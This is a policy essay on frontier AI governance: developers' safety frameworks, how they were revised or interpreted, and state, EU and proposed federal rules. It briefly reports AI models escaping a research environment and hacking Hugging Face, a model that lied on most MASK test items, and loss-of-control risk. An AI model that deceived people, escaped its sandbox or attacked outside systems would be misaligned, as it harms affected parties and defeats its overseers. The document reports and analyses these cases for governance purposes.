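- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says that securing a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

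Anthropic itself pointed to competition, warning that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

The old policy may also have distorted Anthropic's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, said it created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting they had them could force a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Boeing's engineers faced a similar temptation when they rated an MCAS failure as only "major".

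The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe is plausible, but it comes from the company that would have had to pause. The decision is better evidence about incentives than about whether that claim is true, because a developer known for its concern with safety kept the safeguards that were compatible with its business and dropped the promise that might have halted it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, so the company accepted some damage to its reputation.

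The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders may therefore learn more than under the old policy but have less assurance about what the company will do. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

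### xAI's threshold

Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline xAI had accepted at Seoul. It set an unusually clear limit by ruling out deployment of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to say things they do not believe.

Gallagher reports that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just within the limit.

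A narrower rule for coding models might have been reasonable if xAI had written it in advance. There was no outside body to interpret the limit, so xAI decided which products the limit covered. OpenAI also interpreted its own rules in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity. Critics argued that at that level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

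### How far companies kept their 2023 commitments

A watchdog chose those cases, so they can't show how often companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed a set of eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and relied on what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers assigned every score separately, agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their colleagues.

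The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed less than six months earlier. Companies scored much higher on some promises than on others.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 of 16 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 of 16 |
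| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

This pattern fits the distinction between harms that customers notice and harms that fall on others. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a clear market incentive to report capabilities because doing so is also advertising. Protection against model theft, which mainly benefits outsiders, was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the average was 17 percent. Wang and colleagues also report an average of 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.

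The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a firm may have good reason to keep details of its security private. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so protecting models matters less for them. The low scores therefore show that the public had no way to check whether companies kept their promises, but they don't prove that companies broke them.

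High scores are ambiguous too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the rest. The association may have helped its members improve, or the companies that joined may already have been doing more. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they changed because of a commitment, which would help estimate what they would have done without it.

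### The 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

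The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports that the companies have since agreed that by the end of December they will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027 and, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

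The auditor and the deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Carmakers kept their 2016 promise on emergency braking without penalties, but the regulator could count how many new cars had the device. In January it will be just as easy to see whether six companies have hired auditors, but much harder to see whether the audits are thorough, because under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board.

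## What frontier AI laws have changed so far

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some of these voluntary practices legal duties. The leading US developers had already published safety frameworks when the first American law took effect. The laws have led to new documents and may have kept developers from dropping some existing practices. There is little evidence yet that the laws have changed how developers test and secure their models or when they release them.

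### What the laws require

All four sets of rules require covered developers to assess severe risks, write a framework describing how they handle them, and report serious incidents. None requires an authority's approval before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of developments up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found broad agreement on these core duties but less on deadlines and outside checks.

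| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Same as California | Audit required | Evaluation required by the code, with exceptions |

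The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU code is voluntary, but it gives developers who sign it a detailed way to meet the act's broadly worded duties. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they cannot find qualified experts.

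California's main duties fall on developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that this covers five to eight companies. New York adopted the same revenue test. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth as high, at 10²⁵ calculations, and its AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. American laws focus on disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

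The American fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic earns $1 million in less than half an hour at the revenue Gallagher reports for early 2026. The EU act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, that maximum would be about $600 million. Any effect of the state laws on a major release will therefore probably come more from publicity, whistleblowers and the wish not to be caught breaking the law than from the fines.

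Lawmakers removed several stronger duties from the California and New York bills before passing them. Drafts of both required outside evaluation, and an early version of New York's would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This limits how much the laws can be expected to change what developers do.

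The federal government has tried to override these laws but has not succeeded. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were still legislating in June, and Illinois enacted its law in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. A rival Senate plan was still a proposal in October, when Londono (2026) assessed it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*.

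### Safety frameworks before and after

The dates help separate what developers did before the laws from what they did as deadlines approached.

| Date | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their first frameworks | Britain and South Korea host AI safety summits |
| April and May 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic update theirs | |
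| July 2025 | Meta updates its framework | The EU publishes its code of practice |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes its first full framework | The EU's duties begin |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind updates its framework | California's governor signs SB 53 a week later |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate framework for SB 53 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
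| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate framework for the California and EU rules | |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates the five framework updates to between April and September 2025, all before California's governor signed SB 53. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, including smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

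An earlier voluntary promise explains part of that activity. Twenty companies had signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, which called for each to publish a framework by February 2025. If METR's list is complete, at least eight of them still had not done so ten months after the deadline. But the companies that California's law mainly targets were not among them. The law could therefore do little to increase the number of frameworks, though it could still affect what they contain.

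The safety frameworks that companies published left plenty of room for improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them and compared the median with a "peer ceiling", made up of the best score any company achieved on each criterion. For risk governance, including who makes and checks decisions, the median was 20 percent and the ceiling 75 percent. For analysing and evaluating risk, they were 17 and 39 percent. A law that brought every company up to the best existing practice would change a lot, but these laws largely let developers decide what their frameworks contain.

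The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines neared. The timing is the best sign so far that the laws changed what companies wrote, although competition and criticism could have had the same effect. The report also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

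### Documents written for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two sets of rules, one to comply with the law and one voluntary. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first such plan from a major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic says the framework sorts models into tiers by what they can do in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and sabotage, and describes the company's approach to safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice.

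Gallagher calls Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, because the compliance document defines risk tiers without tying binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause because the promise was in the voluntary policy, which it had chosen not to submit as its framework under the law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the same division. OpenAI (2026) describes it as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and leaves practices that go further to the older Preparedness Framework. The company published the new framework on 28 May, five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before the EU could begin to impose fines.

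The compliance document's one firm-sounding rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The document describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the top cyber tier, for instance, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The document does not list the safeguards that each tier requires. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, links its "high" level to particular kinds of safeguard, so critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking it.

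Outside checks are also optional, as OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek the views of independent experts. It makes clearer promises about procedure, committing to review the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

The legal document is broader in one area, harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. The EU code requires signatories to consider this risk. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, so the EU rules seem to have put the subject back into OpenAI's formal risk assessment. The practical change may be small, since OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers for this risk and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

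### Two disputes in February 2026

California's law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the meaning of a vague sentence in one can now have legal consequences. Two disputes arose within weeks of the law taking effect, both over complaints by Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project. The companies' answers below come from Gallagher's account.

The first was the argument over whether OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It held that the requirement covered only models able to work independently for long periods, and said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler,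 rejected OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading was right, a safeguard that depends on an ability the company cannot reliably measure may apply too late or never. Critics would find it harder to make the same complaint under the compliance document that OpenAI published in May, because it requires only "appropriate" safeguards.

The other dispute concerned Google's release on 12 February of an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed it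 was safe to release.

Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. The test score alone doesn't prove this, because a model can also score higher by spending more time on each question. But under Google's framework, the increase in performance triggers extra tests, whichever model produced it. If Google did run those tests, the failure was in disclosure. California requires a developer to publish a report before it releases a new or modified frontier model, so the public should not have to guess which model it is using.

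Both cases show that a framework is hard to enforce when the developer writes it, interprets it and holds most of the evidence, though neither shows that a developer skipped testing altogether.

### Testing, security, incidents and release dates

SB 53 probably adds the most for models that developers use only internally. The Carnegie Endowment (July 2025) reported that no major developer published risk assessments for such models. At that time, the California bill would have required developers to publish them. The final law instead requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of these models as limited and guidance on what to disclose as scarce. The summaries at least go to officials who can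 act on them, which is associated with better results in breach-disclosure laws. But the public cannot see whether developers test internal models any differently as a result.

Security is equally hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's compliance document lists encryption, access controls and outside assessments, but it does not specify which attackers these should stop. In February 2026, Anthropic turned some of its strictest security goals into recommendations for the whole industry, though GovAI notes that this change did not lower any protection already in place. Neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's change is evidence that the law made a company's models harder to steal.

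OpenAI has reported at least one incident to the EU's AI Office and disclosed it publicly, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which cites doubts about whether the US state laws would cover such events. The institute does not treat this as proof that the European system works, because the EU's reporting duty also has important limits. In California, developers report to the emergency services office, which will not publish anonymised summaries until 2027 (Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*).

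The best-known delay of 2026 was not caused by these laws. Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April, and CSIS points out that no authority could have forced it to. Later that spring the US government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June it used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also describes federal action on OpenAI's releases that month. None of the four sets of rules imposes a waiting period, so a change in release dates in 2026 could easily be due to this federal pressure.

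### Do the laws stop developers from retreating?

Part of the case that the laws add little comes from their supporters. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. The California State Assembly's analysis called the final bill very light-touch. If developers would have kept publishing frameworks and test results without the law, it mostly adds compliance costs.

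Supporters reply that companies can drop voluntary practices. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a conservative think tank's comparison of the three state laws, also considers mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

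The two views can lead to the same predictions for the first year. Suppose eight developers publish safety tests for every major model, but without a law, one more would stop each year after the first. The law would add nothing in the first year, one developer's tests in the second and four developers' tests in the fifth. With a timing effect, as in the invented car example, the law's contribution instead shrinks as the market catches up. A study done in 2026 could find no effect because most of the law's benefit would come later.

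Some evidence suggests that developers do retreat from their safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification, and Americans for Responsible Innovation says three developers have walked back or worked around theirs. But SB 53 did not preserve Anthropic's promise to pause, which was perhaps the most demanding commitment any developer had made. Anthropic announced the change openly and gave reasons, so the law's supporters could say that the company at least did not retreat quietly. The law protects the practice of publishing a framework and following it, but a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change. The argument that the law prevents retreat is therefore fairly strong for transparency and much weaker for costly safeguards.

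### Why a clean test is difficult

California's law covers five to eight companies, so one company's decision can change the average by 12 to 20 percentage points. The rules also overlap. The EU's duties began five months before California's, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027. Developers tend to sell the same models in all these places, so there is no market where the leading developers remain unaffected.

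Smaller companies on METR's list, such as Cohere and Magic, are probably below California's thresholds and could serve as a comparison group. A researcher could check whether they weaken their frameworks faster than the covered companies. But the smaller companies also have less money, less press attention and less dangerous models, any of which could explain a difference.

The laws and the companies' safety practices also influenced each other. CSIS found that the laws and the companies' frameworks developed together, with many of the same people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, then led the group that drafted the EU code's measures for reducing risk. Developers advised the legislators and could anticipate the rules. A framework from mid-2025 may therefore be a voluntary practice that the law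 later copied, or an early response to the law.

Better data would show how many of the promised tests developers finish before releasing each model, how much time evaluators have, which faults developers fix, and how often a test result delays or stops a launch. Researchers would need these figures from before 2025 as well as after, and only the companies have them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law largely as a way to generate evidence for later rules. According to the report, California still needs stronger independent evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

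If the summaries that California publishes from 2027 show a rise in reported incidents, this could mean that models are becoming more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that developers are reporting more honestly. The summaries will be anonymised, so they may not show which companies improved.

Illinois's audits looked like a better test when the state passed its law, because most developers had no comparable outside check. But by the time the duty starts in January 2028, six large companies should already have hired auditors under the White House accord. If the Illinois auditors then find good practice, the state will have trouble showing that its law produced it. It would be more informative to compare the two kinds of audit and see whether auditors working under a legal duty find problems that auditors hired under the accord missed, and whether the companies then fix them.

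## Approval, waiting periods and audits proposed for frontier AI

No frontier AI law in force makes a developer wait for permission before releasing a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed stricter federal rules in June 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. Each of their main proposals resembles an older system.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Power over the developer | Closest older system |
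|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory outside testing | Amodei, June | Government can block or reverse a release | Aircraft certification |
| Government evaluation with a deadline | OpenAI, June | None beyond publicity | US drug law before 1962 |
| Yearly audits | OpenAI, June | None beyond publicity | Audits of company accounts |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Amodei, November | Bans one use of the model for 60 to 90 days | The wait before human drug trials |

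### Outside testing with power to block release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed AI oversight based on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

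The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it. Under the framework, a developer publishes test results when it releases a model and a broader risk report every six months, which an independent evaluator reviews. In the main enforcement option, a government agency can step in if documents are missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the reports find a significant risk of catastrophe. One suggested safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, and another would make it go to court. This option doesn't make the developer wait for the review, so a dangerous model could be on sale before any outsider had assessed it.

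Aircraft makers must also show that dangerous failures are rare enough to meet numerical limits. Nobody can calculate how often a model would help someone make a weapon, because that depends on who tries and how. Outside testers would depend on the developer for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing for the 737 MAX. The framework tries to prevent this by giving testers unredacted reports and access to the developer's most capable models.

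Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell examined the other obvious precedent, drug approval, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as requiring a minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends on the results, and they find that frontier AI fits it badly in several ways. The product is hard to define because customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, whereas a pill is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy. A drug trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs, but nobody has a full list of the harms a model might cause. Those harms can also spread far beyond the user, and several companies may share the work of building and running one system.

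Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval for AI outright. They expect better tests, and experience with other AI rules, to solve some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that argues for seriously considering approval, likewise makes seven recommendations to prepare for it.

### Government evaluation with a deadline

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) gives the central role to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Khan (2026) goes through the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend safeguards, but it could not stop a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

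OpenAI's plan is weaker than the 1938 drug law, which also treated official silence as permission but let officials object. It differs even more from current drug reviews. If the FDA misses a target date, the drug stays off the market, so the firm has a strong incentive to give reviewers what they need. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer gains if the evaluators run out of time. The law could reduce this problem by starting the review period only when CAISI has all the information it asked for.

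Khan points out that the requirement would be weaker when CAISI received more models than it could evaluate in the time allowed. If it could finish six evaluations and developers submitted ten models, four could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a short extension. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts.

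A published warning might still deter large customers, but it would not stop a developer willing to accept the bad publicity. Khan considers this the plan's weakest point when the possible harm is catastrophic.

### Required audits

OpenAI's blueprint would also make large developers hire an outside auditor every year, as Illinois will from 2028. Companies already hire and pay their financial auditors, but financial auditing has common standards and many qualified firms. Khan finds that AI auditing has neither. The auditor would mainly check whether the developer followed the rules and its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could easily pass.

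There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to commission pollution audits. Auditors hired by the plants often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

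Anthropic's framework includes similar ideas, such as pooled funding, official ratings of evaluators and random assignment in high-stakes cases. Rechecking would be harder for AI than for pollution, because a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again but may disagree with the first inspector's judgement about catastrophic risk. Khan suggests that government staff could do the assessments, since the United States has only about five frontier developers.

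### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI models help build better models, which then speed up the work further.

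The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The company can still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

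Like the 30-day wait before human drug trials, Amodei's proposed wait would come before a risky step in development, not before sale. But the FDA can forbid the trial during those 30 days. A waiting period alone gives nobody the power to forbid the next step, so its value depends on what people do with the time.

The wait would delay research less than a complete halt would, because the developer could keep using its older models. If those models let researchers work at 80 percent of the speed that the new model would allow, a 75-day wait would set them back by only 15 days.

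Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is far too short. He calculates that if self-improvement ran through six more generations of Claude models, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days in total, while the period Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months.

### When delay adds safety

A wait of T days is worth having if

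p · d(T) · H > c · T

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d(T) is the chance that the wait leads to its repair, H is the harm the flaw would cause and c is the cost of each day. d(T) should include only repairs that the developer would not otherwise have made in time.

The numbers in this example are invented. If c is $5 million, a 75-day wait costs $375 million. If p is 2 percent and the wait has a 30 percent chance of leading to a repair, the wait is worth having only if the harm would exceed $62.5 billion. The table compares this wait with a shorter and a longer one.

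| Length of wait | Chance of repair | Cost | Gain if harm is $50 billion | Gain if harm is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | $70 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| 75 days | 30% | $375 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| 150 days | 35% | $750 million | $350 million | $700 million |

If the harm would be $50 billion, only the 14-day wait is worth its cost. At $100 billion the 75-day wait is the best of the three, and at $1 trillion the 150-day wait is. Later days of waiting add less benefit in this example because testers find the easier flaws first. People who expect only moderate harm can reasonably favour a short wait, while those who fear a catastrophe find 14 days far too short.

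A developer may choose not to wait even when waiting would benefit society. If it has a 50 percent chance of being held responsible for a $100 billion harm, its expected gain from the 75-day wait is $300 million, which is less than the wait costs. It would also lose business to competitors, unless the law made them wait too.

There is little evidence on how much a delay helps developers fix problems. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Developers can evidently use the extra time, but we can't tell from that number how many of the issues were serious, or how many the staff would have fixed anyway. Anthropic also moved more people to security work, which it could have done without a delay.

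### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but could also cause a disaster. In the model, society learns about the risk over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too quickly.

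Joshua Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for delaying AI adoption depends on how people learn about its harms. If they discover harms mainly by using AI, they learn little by waiting and would find problems sooner with faster adoption. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it.

d(T) is close to zero for a flaw that only ordinary use can reveal, as was roughly the case with ChatGPT's excessive flattery. OpenAI could withdraw that update, but the release of a dangerous virus with a model's help could not be undone. Delay is therefore most useful when testers can find a flaw in advance and the harm would be permanent. Self-improvement may cause permanent harm, because a flawed model could pass its flaws on to the models it helps build, but it is much less clear that testers could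 find such flaws in 60 to 90 days.

### Are the tests good enough?

Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. Amodei warns that rules written too early can miss the biggest risks. He says, based on Anthropic's experience with its own policies, that requirements that matter very little can take up 95 percent of compliance effort.

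Even an unreliable test can be useful if failing it leads to a short delay rather than a permanent ban. Of 1,000 models in the invented example, 20 have a serious flaw. Suppose a test flags 16 of these and 98 of the 980 sound models. Most of the flagged models are sound, but delaying only those flagged would hold up 114 models instead of all 1,000, while still catching 16 of the 20 flawed ones.

| Models delayed for 75 days | Cost | Expected harm prevented, at $50 billion per flaw |
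|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $375 billion | $300 billion |
| The 114 flagged | $43 billion | $240 billion |

The result would be worse if developers trained their models to pass the test, as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crash-tested. It would also be worse if the regulator kept flagged models off the market for years. An immature test is therefore a better basis for a short hold and a closer look than for a final refusal.

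### Do the rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules that its competitors would struggle to meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks also expects models to wait in long queues for approval. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks says the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would burden smaller developers, since leading models use about 100 times as much computing.

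Anthropic's June framework deals with part of this objection because it would exempt a small company with one large model. It covers only developers that exceed the computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Compliance would still take a larger share of revenue from a company just above the threshold than from a much larger one. If it cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.03 percent at the annual rate of $65 billion that Kahn reports for Anthropic in August 2026. Evidence on medical devices also suggests that heavy review keeps some new firms out.

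Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison is weak because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But the cost of computing for training probably keeps out many more competitors than an audit would.

The design of the tests is a more plausible route to regulatory capture than the waiting period. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of self-improvement together with the developers, and Khan warns that whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous. The waiting period is hard to explain as an attempt at capture, because it would hold back the developer with the strongest model the most and give the others time to catch up.

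### Developers abroad

Sacks also argues that China would not accept the same limits. According to Parekh, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A complete 75-day halt would use up 20 to 40 percent of that lead. If developers lost only 15 days because they kept working with older models, they would give up 4 to 8 percent of it, though the loss would recur with each new generation of models.

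Delay also prevents less harm if a foreign company soon releases a model with the same flaw. Amodei would address this by combining the rules with tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China and with international coordination on safety. A mandated standard could also cover foreign companies that sell in the United States, as the rules for cars and drugs do, but it would do much less about a model that anyone can download from abroad.

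### Models used only inside the company

Approval before release would miss harm that happens during development. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and was adding closer monitoring and more restrictive test environments.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that Amodei's November plan would require developers to assess a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would let the government block a training run as well as a release. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train. It is more like the FDA's control over human trials than like aircraft certification, because the regulator can stop the experiment itself.

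Drug trials are easier to police, however, because a late-stage trial needs hundreds of patients and their doctors, and a firm would struggle to run one in secret. A developer can use a model internally without any outsider knowing, so a ban on using it to build the next model would depend on whistleblowers and on evaluators with access to the company's systems. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they proposed no government role or means of enforcement.

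### Would approval weaken liability?

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability requires no official test and creates no approval queue, but it is weakest against the largest harms, and Khan adds that a lawsuit does not undo a catastrophe.

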